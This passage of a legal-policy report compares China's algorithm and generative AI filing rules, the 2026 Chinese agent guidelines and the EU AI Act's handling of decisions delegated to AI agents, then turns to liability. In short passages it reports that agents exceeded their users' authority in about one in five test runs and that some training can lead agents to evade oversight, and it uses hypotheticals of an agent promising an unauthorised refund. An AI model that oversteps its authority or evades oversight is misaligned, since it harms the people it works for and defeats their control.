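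The Provisions cover all five types of algorithm only when an online service uses them "to provide information to users". A delivery app does this when it shows a courier his next order. The Provisions fit less well when a bank's AI agent refuses loans in the back office, because the agent makes a decision about the applicant but may never show her any information.

The duty to file is narrower still, applying to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that they can shape public opinion or get people to act together. A 2018 regulation on security assessments gives examples such as forums, chat groups, short video and live streaming. But the first thirty filed algorithms, which the CAC published in August 2022, included software for dispatching deliveries and recommending products, so officials evidently interpret the test broadly.

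A company files online within ten working days of starting the service. It gives its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report on the algorithm, and the text it proposes to publish. If the filing is complete, the national or provincial regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. The company must display the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the entry. It must report any change in the filed information within ten working days.

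Algorithm filing is therefore closer to a notification than a licence. A service may run for up to eight weeks before it has a filing number, and the regulator only has to check that the filing is complete. The CAC can assess the algorithm's security later and set a deadline for fixing problems. Services that must file also have to carry out a separate security assessment.

Anyone can look up filed algorithms on a public website, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). The public entry leaves out the company's self-assessment, which the regulator can see. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du found in a 2022 study for the Carnegie Endowment that the form also includes questions about the datasets behind a model and whether they contain biometric or identity data.

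The regulator first warns a company that fails to file and orders it to correct this. It can impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if the company refuses or the circumstances are serious. Reed Smith puts the maximum fine at about $14,700 but adds that the authorities can also shut down a service or revoke a business licence, which would worry a large platform far more.

### The separate register for generative AI

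China regulates generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, under measures in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public its own generative model must file that service with the CAC. A company whose app uses a model someone else has already filed registers the app with the local regulator instead. In practice, only Chinese companies and foreign companies with a local presence can file, according to Reed Smith.

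A chatbot may need to file under both systems because it uses an algorithm that generates content. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at Han Kun, describes a further filing duty under the 2023 rules on synthetic media. The duty applies to companies that supply the technology as well as to those that run the service.

Generative AI filing is much closer to a licence, because a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the model to the public. The technical standard behind the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions about 31 kinds of risk. Testers sample at least 1,000, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The first group of risks is content that violates "socialist core values". Discrimination is also on the list, but testers look for it in what the model writes, so a model could pass and still refuse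 loans unfairly.

The table shows how quickly the register has grown. The figures up to December 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for January and February 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The figures for the last two months come from a Digital Policy Alert entry of May.

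| Period | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| Total | 868 | 530 |

These figures do not separate agents from other services. An agent built on a filed model would appear among the registered apps if the company offers it to the public, but it would not appear in any of the figures if only the company's own staff use it.

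### Duties to couriers, shoppers and people refused

Besides the filing requirement, Article 20 of the 2022 Provisions requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, working time and rewards. The article does not define an acceptable algorithm, but government guidance from 2021 tells food delivery platforms not to base couriers' targets on the "strictest algorithm". For example, if the fastest courier covers a route in 22 minutes and a typical one needs 30, the platform should not expect everyone to do it in 22.

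Article 21 forbids companies from using consumers' preferences or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices or other terms for them. A travel site would clearly breach this rule if it noticed that a customer always books the same hotel without comparing prices and charged her 20 percent more than a new customer for the same room. A discount for first-time customers is harder to classify because it also produces two prices, but every new customer gets it on the same terms.

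The Provisions set no fines of their own for breaches of these two articles. Article 31 lets regulators fine a company for failing to file, or for failing to explain an algorithm that has a major influence on users' rights. Article 32 refers regulators to other laws on price discrimination, pay and rest. A regulator that wants to punish a delivery platform for impossible deadlines therefore has to find a breach of another law, such as labour law.

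The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives individuals stronger rights. Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results fair. If a decision has a major influence on a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

As in South Korea, the company may automate the decision until the person objects, but Article 24 has none of the Korean law's exclusions. A borrower in Shanghai can therefore refuse an automated rejection even if she agreed to automated processing when she applied. Article 24 does not set a deadline or specify what an explanation must contain or what happens after someone refuses a decision, though the sensible reading is that a person has to decide the case again. If the company rejects the borrower's request, she can sue.

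Article 55 of the same law requires a company to assess the impact before it uses personal information for automated decisions. The company must consider whether the processing is lawful and necessary, how it affects people and whether the safeguards match the risk, and it must keep the report for at least three years. This duty applies whether or not a system can shape public opinion, so it covers a bank's internal lending agent as well as a video app. But the bank does not have to send its report to the CAC.

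The penalties are also much larger. A serious violation of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring a fine of 50 million yuan, 500 times the maximum under the Provisions, or 5 percent of the company's turnover in the previous year.

### What the regulator enforces

Chinese regulators often enforce rules through campaigns against many companies at once. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million items of illegal content in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所. A similar campaign in 2025 listed generative AI services without a filing or registration among its first targets, so companies that offer AI to the public without filing risk enforcement.

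Other campaigns deal with decisions. On 8 May 2026 the CAC reported the first results of a "negative list" of practices that food delivery and other everyday service platforms may not use in their algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms*. The authorities had met in February to advance a trial of the list, so the platforms had about three months to respond. A courier who sued over his own deadlines would probably wait longer than that, and a win would change little for other couriers.

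### The 2026 guidelines on agents

On the same day, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the economic planning agency and the industry ministry published their agent guidelines, officially titled *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. The guidelines define an agent as a system that can interact and execute as well as decide, so software that only scores loan applications falls outside the definition. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) says that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions create risks of leaked data, unauthorized actions and loss of control.

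Item 6 contains the three classes of decision: those made by the user, those that need authorization, and those made by the agent. Under the same item, the user must know about the agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say over them, and the agent must stay within its authorization.

The guidelines do not assign specific decisions to the classes. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may make payments, delete files, submit government forms or approve loans, and the guidelines answer none of these questions. Each agent supplier will have to draw its own lines until a standard or a regulator does. Having the final say also gives the user little control over some actions. Once a manufacturer's agent has signed a contract, the manufacturer usually cannot withdraw because a manager dislikes the price, since the other party now has rights under the contract. For such actions, the user has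 to exercise control before the agent acts.

Under item 11, in "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's own regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely instead on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An early example is a pact on how agents handle personal information, which the China Internet Association released in July and which involves Baidu and other companies, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

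The text does not list the sensitive sectors. Finance and health care are likely candidates. The June issue of 植德律师事务所's digest reports that the financial regulator issued guidance on AI in banking and insurance that month. Recruitment is less certain, because the item on human resources covers agents for job placement, training, social insurance and labour disputes, but not the screening of applicants.

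A recall is the most unusual of the three tools. A regulator that found a fault in a lending agent could have the supplier withdraw it from every bank at once, without borrowers having to challenge their refusals one by one. But the guidelines do not mention people whom the agent has already refused. They would still be without a loan unless the bank also reopened their files.

### Do the guidelines bind anyone?

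The agent guidelines contain 38 numbered tasks, many of which begin with verbs such as "explore", "encourage" and "study", but no starting date or penalties. The text does not support accounts that the guidelines became enforceable on 15 July 2026. By contrast, the 2022 Provisions, a binding rule from the same regulator, were issued as a numbered order in the names of the heads of four departments, with 35 articles, a starting date and fines.

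Even item 11 does not create a duty to file. It provides for filing, testing and recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so the duty has to come from one of those. The opening principles, in Sinocism's translation, set a goal of governance that is "well-aligned with existing policies and regulations", which also suggests the drafters did not mean to create a new legal regime.

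The three bodies that issued the guidelines are committed to them, and local officials will normally treat them as instructions. A company that wants government contracts or a permit would be unwise to ignore them. But no regulator can fine a company merely for breaching them, and a person refused a loan cannot rely on them in court as binding rules.

The measure that took effect on 15 July is a different one, on AI companions. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms the date and that five agencies issued the measure. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* explains that providers are liable if they do not comply. The final version covers only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts productivity assistants, according to AI Safety in China's *China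 bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. It therefore does not cover an agent that sorts loan applications.

The confusion probably comes from the word "agent", which can mean a chatbot companion as well as purchasing software. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom agents with humanlike features in their chatbots before the companion rules took effect. Both companies chose 15 July for the shutdown, according to Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*. ByteDance attributed the change in its Doubao chatbot to a "product adjustment", and an analyst Ma and Zhang interviewed thought the feature's limited commercial value was also a reason. Some users objected because they had lost a long-term companion.

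Binding rules on agents may follow. In July 2026 China's standards authority approved a project for a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a state research centre for industrial cybersecurity. Companies may not sell products that fail a mandatory standard, so the standard could give the guidelines legal force they now lack. But it is likely to focus on security. The main standards committee's report on agents, which AI Safety in China summarizes, identifies eleven threats and deals mostly with problems such as leaked data, unauthorized tool use and failures that spread between systems. An agent could avoid these problems and still reject people it should accept.

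A separate standard for connecting agents gives each one a digital identity, as Cao (2026) describes in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. The guidelines also propose platforms where developers would register their agents and declare the agents' capabilities. If registration became compulsory, the state would have a list of agents as well as one of public services.

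The prospects for a general AI law are less certain. The planning agency promised in July to speed up the legislation, and China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's work plan for 2026 has the same aim. Yet two state media articles in April argued that the time was not right for a single law, according to AI Safety in China. The newsletter also describes a draft by scholars at Nanjing University that would classify AI in employment, finance and health care as high-risk and give rights to the people affected. The government has not adopted it.

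### Does filing constrain an agent?

Suppose a software company in Hangzhou wants to sell a hiring agent to employers. Reed Smith warns that Chinese regulators are likely to treat a product for customers, suppliers or other outsiders as a service to the public, which triggers both algorithm filing and generative AI filing. The company would then have to describe the agent, assess its risks and use a model that regulators accept. If it skips these steps, it could lose its market. Filing makes the company consider the agent's faults at the start, whereas an employer can sue only after a faulty agent has caused harm. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) similarly argues that China already has a working control on the release of powerful models.

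The argument for having to file is weaker for employers who buy the agent, and weaker still for a bank that builds its own. Neither has to file just because its staff use an agent internally, since the generative AI measures exempt organizations that do not offer their AI to the public. The CAC would know that the hiring agent exists but not which employers let it reject applicants without a recruiter. Whether an organization must file depends on who built the agent and who can use it, and hardly at all on what the agent decides. An employer whose agent interviews applicants by chat might have to file, because applicants are outsiders, but the filing would cover the chat and not the rejections.

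According to AI Safety in China, Chinese measures from April 2026 also require companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a further review by experts. China's general ethics rules of 2023 already require such an expert review for highly autonomous decision systems in settings with risks to safety or health. That could include a hospital's triage agent, though probably not a lender's agent. An ethics committee normally belongs to the company whose project it reviews, so its independence is limited.

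Filed descriptions also go out of date quickly. The Provisions require an update when the filed information changes, but an agent can behave differently without any such change. One employer might tell the hiring agent to prefer local graduates, and another might tell it to reject anyone with a six-month CV gap. Neither instruction appears in the supplier's file. If the supplier replaces the model, the algorithm's name, field and type stay the same. Only the self-assessment might need revision, and the Provisions do not specify whether it does. An employer's impact assessment under Article 55 is more likely to record employers' instructions, provided the employer revises it when they change.

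The most serious objection to the filing rules is that most of them protect public order better than they protect a rejected applicant. The draft of the 2022 Provisions barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the CAC and the other departments dropped this from the final text, which instead prohibits unlawful or harmful keywords. The test questions for generative AI begin with political content, and the results of the July campaign included a count of deleted posts. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues more broadly that China's approach centres on state control and gives little attention to rights. Eco-Business' essay *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* credits China with an extensive framework for AI risks, and it is right about the quantity of rules.

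Defenders of filing can reply that a regulator has to know which systems exist before it can fix problems with them. Canada's government long had no complete list of its own AI systems, and outsiders in New York City could not tell which employers were using hiring software that the law covers. The CAC has a list of services and the company responsible for each. The negative list for delivery platforms shows how a regulator can act on a whole group of companies at once, which is much easier when it knows who runs which algorithm.

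This knowledge could be especially useful for agents, because many of them are built on the same few models. Registered apps in China must display the name and filing number of the model they use. If a model were found to treat a gap in a CV as a sign of dishonesty, the CAC could identify every registered app built on it within a day or so. A regulator in Colorado would have to ask each company, or wait until it had enough complaints to see a pattern.

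The reply is convincing for agents that suppliers sell or offer to the public, but not for an agent that a bank built for itself. The advantage also depends on officials using the list to protect the people whom agents turn down. A rejected applicant cannot read the supplier's self-assessment to check whether anyone considered the fault that affected her.

The state also promotes AI. The guidelines encourage the use of agents in credit approval, social insurance and administrative approvals, and the CAC's explanation of them cites a national target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027. A guide translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, encourages government offices to use AI models and urges lower-level offices to share their superiors' systems. A benefits office that uses such a system to suspend payments answers to officials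 who want it to use more AI.

The planned filing for sensitive sectors could close part of the gap if banks, hospitals and public offices had to file the agents they use and the decisions they let those agents make. If only suppliers had to file, the CAC would learn little more about delegated decisions than it does now. Item 11 does not specify whether suppliers or the organizations using the agents would have to file.

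## System-wide duties under the EU AI Act

From 2 December 2027, an EU bank that builds a lending agent for its own staff will have to meet all the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, whereas a Chinese bank that does the same does not have to file the agent with the internet regulator. Like EU safety law for toys or lifts, the Act requires whoever supplies a product to check it before people use it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), calls the Act "product legislation" built around placing a system on the market and putting it into service. A bank that starts using its own agent puts it into service, so it is both the provider and the deployer.

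### Classification by intended purpose

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas.

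Annex III matters far more for delegated decisions because it includes software for filtering job applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal, granting or reclaiming essential public benefits, assessing a person's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance.

Careful human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect" on classification because it does not change what the system is for. A hiring agent is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every file.

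The list is exhaustive, and many agents fall outside it. It does not include choosing tenants for a private landlord, pricing car insurance, closing an email account or buying parts from suppliers, and it expressly excludes software that detects financial fraud. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. Nannini and colleagues matched common types of agent to EU rules and classed recruitment agents as high-risk, but customer service and accounting agents as high-risk only if they took part in decisions on matters such as credit.

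The credit entry also covers people, not companies. If a bank checks an owner's personal finances because he is backing a loan to his company, the European Commission does not count this as assessing a person's creditworthiness, since the company is the main beneficiary. The owner might have a better argument under the GDPR, where the test is how the decision affects him.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

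Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system listed in Annex III if its task is too minor to materially influence the outcome. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software may sort university applications by level of study, flag incomplete forms so that an office can return them, or find the legal provisions an official needs for a benefits claim. But ranking the documents in a file as "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a procedural task, and recommending an outcome goes beyond preparatory work.

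A provider cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their finances or reliability. An agent that reads an applicant's bank statements to judge whether she will repay a loan is profiling her, so it is high-risk even if it only writes a note for the loan officer.

A supplier might try to avoid the rules by splitting an agent into parts. Suppose a hiring agent has five modules that sort the mailbox, extract data from CVs, remove duplicates, rank candidates and draft emails. The first three might each qualify for the exemption if sold separately, but the Commission would assess all five together. It expressly extends this approach to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This makes sense because a candidate can lose the job through an error made before the ranking, such as a misread CV.

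The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. New York City employers, by comparison, could decide that the hiring law did not cover their software without telling anyone. But a provider that thinks its agent is not on the Annex III list does not have to register it, so some EU decisions of this kind will also go unreported.

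### What the provider must build in

The provider of a high-risk agent must manage the agent's risks for as long as it is in use. Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. It must also test the agent against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand. The Act does not specify a number for these thresholds, so the provider of a hiring agent might decide, for example, that women's selection rate must be at least 80% of men's.

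Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify when the system creates a risk or changes substantially. For most systems, the Act does not list the events to record, so the provider of an agent must choose whether to log only the final ranking or every search, email and tool result. Only the longer log would show why the agent dropped a particular file.

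Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, although the experiments on human review suggest that awareness alone will do little. Reversing a hiring agent's output is of little use once the agent has emailed a rejection, so a compliant agent would probably have to delay its emails. Nannini and colleagues add that some training methods can lead agents to evade oversight.

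Providers check their own compliance for almost every use in Annex III, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. National authorities can inspect the system later. Fines for breaching the main duties of providers and deployers can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

### What the organization using the agent must do

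Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system and tell people when they use it to make, or help make, decisions about them. They must also keep the logs for at least six months, whereas Colorado requires records to be kept for three years. If an applicant first suspects discrimination in the eighth month, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the best evidence.

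The duty to suspend use is the strongest constraint on an agent that is already making decisions. If the deployer has reason to think that the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. For example, an employer that discovers its agent is rejecting far more women than men for no good reason would have to stop using it, which would protect the remaining applicants even if no one had complained. But the employer has to notice the problem first. The Act requires it to monitor the agent on the basis of the provider's instructions, and if these do not mention comparing rejection rates, the employer may never do so.

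Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organizations that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life or health insurance. They must describe who the system may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then report the result to the authority. Under the AI omnibus, they may refer to their GDPR impact assessment instead of repeating it. The omnibus also requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, to develop a questionnaire for them.

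A benefits office or a lender must therefore carry out this assessment, but an ordinary private employer does not have to, even though hiring is on the high-risk list.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

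The GDPR's right to an explanation, as the CJEU developed it in the Dun & Bradstreet case, concerns solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took a real part. If a recruiter reads an application properly and then follows an agent's recommendation to reject it, the applicant has no rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, but she could use Article 86 to learn what the agent recommended and why the employer turned her down.

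Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where EU law does not already provide one. It sets no deadline for the explanation and does not entitle anyone to a new decision. A job applicant who learns that the agent confused her with someone else must rely on other laws, such as the GDPR's right to correct personal data, or on the employer's goodwill.

The starting date of this right is unclear. The omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classification and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a rejected applicant could argue that she has had the right since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But probably no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, in which case Article 86 would have no effect before December 2027.

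### What applies until December 2027

The Council gave its final approval to the AI omnibus on 29 June 2026. Legislators wanted to give companies more time, mainly because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the duties for model suppliers |
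| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems used by public authorities |

Some of the bans already affect agents. A benefits office may not let an agent penalize claimants for unrelated behaviour, which is a form of social scoring. An employer may not use AI to recognize emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission treats a person's voice and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not what they type. An agent that interviews applicants by phone therefore may not infer emotions from their voices, but the ban probably does not prevent a chat agent from inferring them from written answers.

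The transparency duties were not postponed with the others, as the law firm COBALT (2026) points out. Article 50 requires providers to design agents that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July, according to Piñeiro (2026). The provider of a hiring agent must therefore make sure that applicants who chat with it know it is not a person, but Article 50 does not require anyone to tell them whether it also decided to reject them.

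The AI Office has started enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The rules cover areas such as documentation, copyright and large-scale risks, so they do little to help someone whose loan application an agent has rejected.

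The duties may also start later than December 2027 for many agents. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it may keep selling that system without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could benefit from this rule. However, suppliers regularly replace the language model underlying an agent. The omnibus does not specify whether this is a significant change, but it probably is if the model makes the judgments about applicants.

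### A general agent has no fixed purpose

Classification by intended purpose works well for software with one job, such as scoring loan applications, but many companies now buy a general office agent and give it a different task every day. Osmond and Jego regard the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose as its basic flaw. They argue that a developer cannot foresee what an agent will do, because the agent generates its own steps toward a goal.

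Their argument is stronger for some parts of the Act than for others. A provider can classify a hiring agent without predicting whether it will check a company register or search the web, because selecting applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses whatever steps the agent takes. But Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, which is much harder if the provider cannot list the agent's likely steps. For a general office agent, even classification is difficult, because the provider may not know that a customer will use it for hiring.

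In the draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose and the system is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. The provider of an agent that most customers use to write emails would therefore have to either exclude high-risk uses clearly in all its materials or meet the high-risk duties.

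Most providers will probably exclude high-risk uses, and the duties may then fall on the customer. Suppose a manager at a firm with 40 employees tells an agent, "Read the applications in the shared mailbox and tell me which ten people to invite." Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of a provider. The manager's instruction may be such a change, in which case the firm would owe risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it did not write.

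The firm may also have to manage without the supplier's help. The same article normally requires a system's original provider to give the new provider documentation, information about known failures, and technical access for testing, but not if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A small firm could not realistically meet the duties without that help, so it would be sensible not to use a general agent for hiring. Many managers will do it anyway, and an authority would struggle to detect an instruction typed into an ordinary office program.

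The AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including many general agents from large AI companies. National authorities supervise the firms that use these agents, except firms in the same corporate group as the provider. In the example, the AI Office would check whether the supplier had excluded hiring, while a national authority would supervise the firm.

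### An agent that changes after its assessment

An agent's behaviour can drift, meaning it changes after the provider has assessed the system, even if nobody changes the program. For example, the agent may keep notes on earlier cases or adapt to user feedback.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system is substantially modified. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

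Suppose the provider of a hiring agent tests it on 1,000 stored applications before selling it, and the agent rejects 600. At one employer, the agent keeps notes on which candidates the recruiters later hired. Six months later it rejects 680 of the same 1,000, and most of the additional 80 are over 50. If the provider had not planned for the notes to have this effect, the agent has probably become a substantially modified system. Unless someone repeated the test during those months, nobody knows when the agent's decisions changed or which applicants were affected.

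Nannini and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". This conclusion applies only to drift that cannot be traced. The provider in the example could clear the agent's notes after each vacancy, keep the model version fixed and rerun the 1,000 applications every week. It would then notice a shift within days and could show an authority what had changed. The drawback is that the agent would learn less from experience, but it could comply.

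Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that agents strain three of the Act's assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company's role is distinct. They use the example of an AI agent that ran an office vending machine. In late 2025 an improved version did much better than its predecessor in the offices of its developer, Anthropic. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The losses were small and models have improved since, but the example shows that results in one workplace may be a poor guide to results in another. This weakens any assessment that a provider makes before it sells a hiring agent to 500 employers.

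The Act partly deals with this through monitoring. Providers must collect information on how their high-risk systems perform after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for this by 2 September 2027. But monitoring finds only what the provider looks for, and it also has to reach a proper conclusion when a system fails. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond to an incident by saying it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. Applicants would then face a new model whose faults nobody has found yet.

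### Can standards and guidance close the gap?

Nannini and colleagues also provide the best reply to the claim that the Act does not fit agents. The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover agents, so legislators do not need to amend it each time the technology changes. The details can come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by the European standards bodies. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

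Drafts of these standards cover some of the difficulties with agents. The risk management draft, for example, requires providers to take a system's autonomy and adaptiveness into account. But by early 2026 only the quality management standard had completed its public enquiry, and the standards bodies aimed to finish the rest in the last quarter of the year. The Future Society, a policy organization where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, has concluded that the standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents.

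The reply therefore settles whether the Act covers agents, but not how a provider can show that a particular agent complies. A standard could help a great deal by specifying, for example, how often to repeat a test, how much change is acceptable and which of an agent's steps to log.

There is little official guidance on agents. In early 2026 the AI Office had published none, and the Act's official help service described its views on them as "only preliminary". The main addition since then has been the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May, which mention agentic systems only briefly, in explaining that linked components count as one system. By early December the Commission appears not to have published guidelines devoted to agents.

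The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act with final authority. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could explain whether a manager's one-sentence instruction is enough to make a firm the provider of a hiring system.

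## Who answers for what an agent does

The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to prepare and monitor high-risk agents, but it does not settle who pays when an agent makes a promise that nobody at the organization wanted. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Liability therefore depends mostly on contract law, tort law and the practice of regulators. The first step is to determine whose promise it was, which is called attribution.

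Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer its customers. The agent is allowed to refund purchases up to 30 days old, and a manager decides on older ones. A customer no longer wants a laptop she bought four months ago for €900. The laptop works, so she has no legal right to return it. The agent replies that the shop will refund the full price if she sends the laptop back. She posts it the same day, and the manager refuses to pay because nobody authorised the refund.

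### Tool, employee or legal agent

If the agent is a tool, its message is the shop's message, just as if a clerk had typed it. Courts deciding whether a contract exists mostly ask what a reasonable customer would have understood, and this customer would have taken the message as an offer, so the shop owes her €900. The tool model is less helpful to someone who sues for harm and has no promise to rely on. Reed and colleagues point out that an owner's responsibility for a faulty machine depends on whether the owner could foresee the risk and what precautions the owner took.

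An employer answers for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it forbade them. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable after one of its drivers blocked a rival's bus and overturned it, although the company had forbidden this in writing. By the same reasoning, the shop's 30-day rule would be no defence. But the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and software can't commit one because it owes nobody a duty. A court would have to extend the rule to software by analogy.

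In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position. The principal is bound by what it authorised. It is also bound if its own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, which is called apparent authority. The shop put its AI agent in charge of customer messages, and the customer could not see the 30-day limit, so she could reasonably believe that the agent had authority to promise the refund. It would not be reasonable for her to believe that the agent had authority to offer her a tenth of the company.

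Apparent authority best explains which promises should bind the shop, but software is not a person. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which US courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A human agent who exceeds her authority may also have to compensate the other side herself, which software cannot do because it has no money.

### Contracts that software makes

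UNCITRAL, the UN trade law body, follows the tool model in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the General Assembly recommended to all states in December 2024. Its guide to the law describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law binds nobody until a state enacts it.

Article 7 lets the parties agree in advance how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. Under the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. By all three factors, that person is the shop. Under Article 7, the shop also cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

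Article 8 contains the exception, which states may leave out. The other party may not rely on an action if the user of the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The customer had no reason to question a €900 refund for a €900 laptop, but if the agent had offered her €9,000, she should have realised that something had gone wrong.

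The shop may also fail to show that it could not have expected the refund. In October 2026 researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon reported that AI agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of test runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). As such results become better known, it becomes harder for a company to argue that it could not have expected an unauthorised act.

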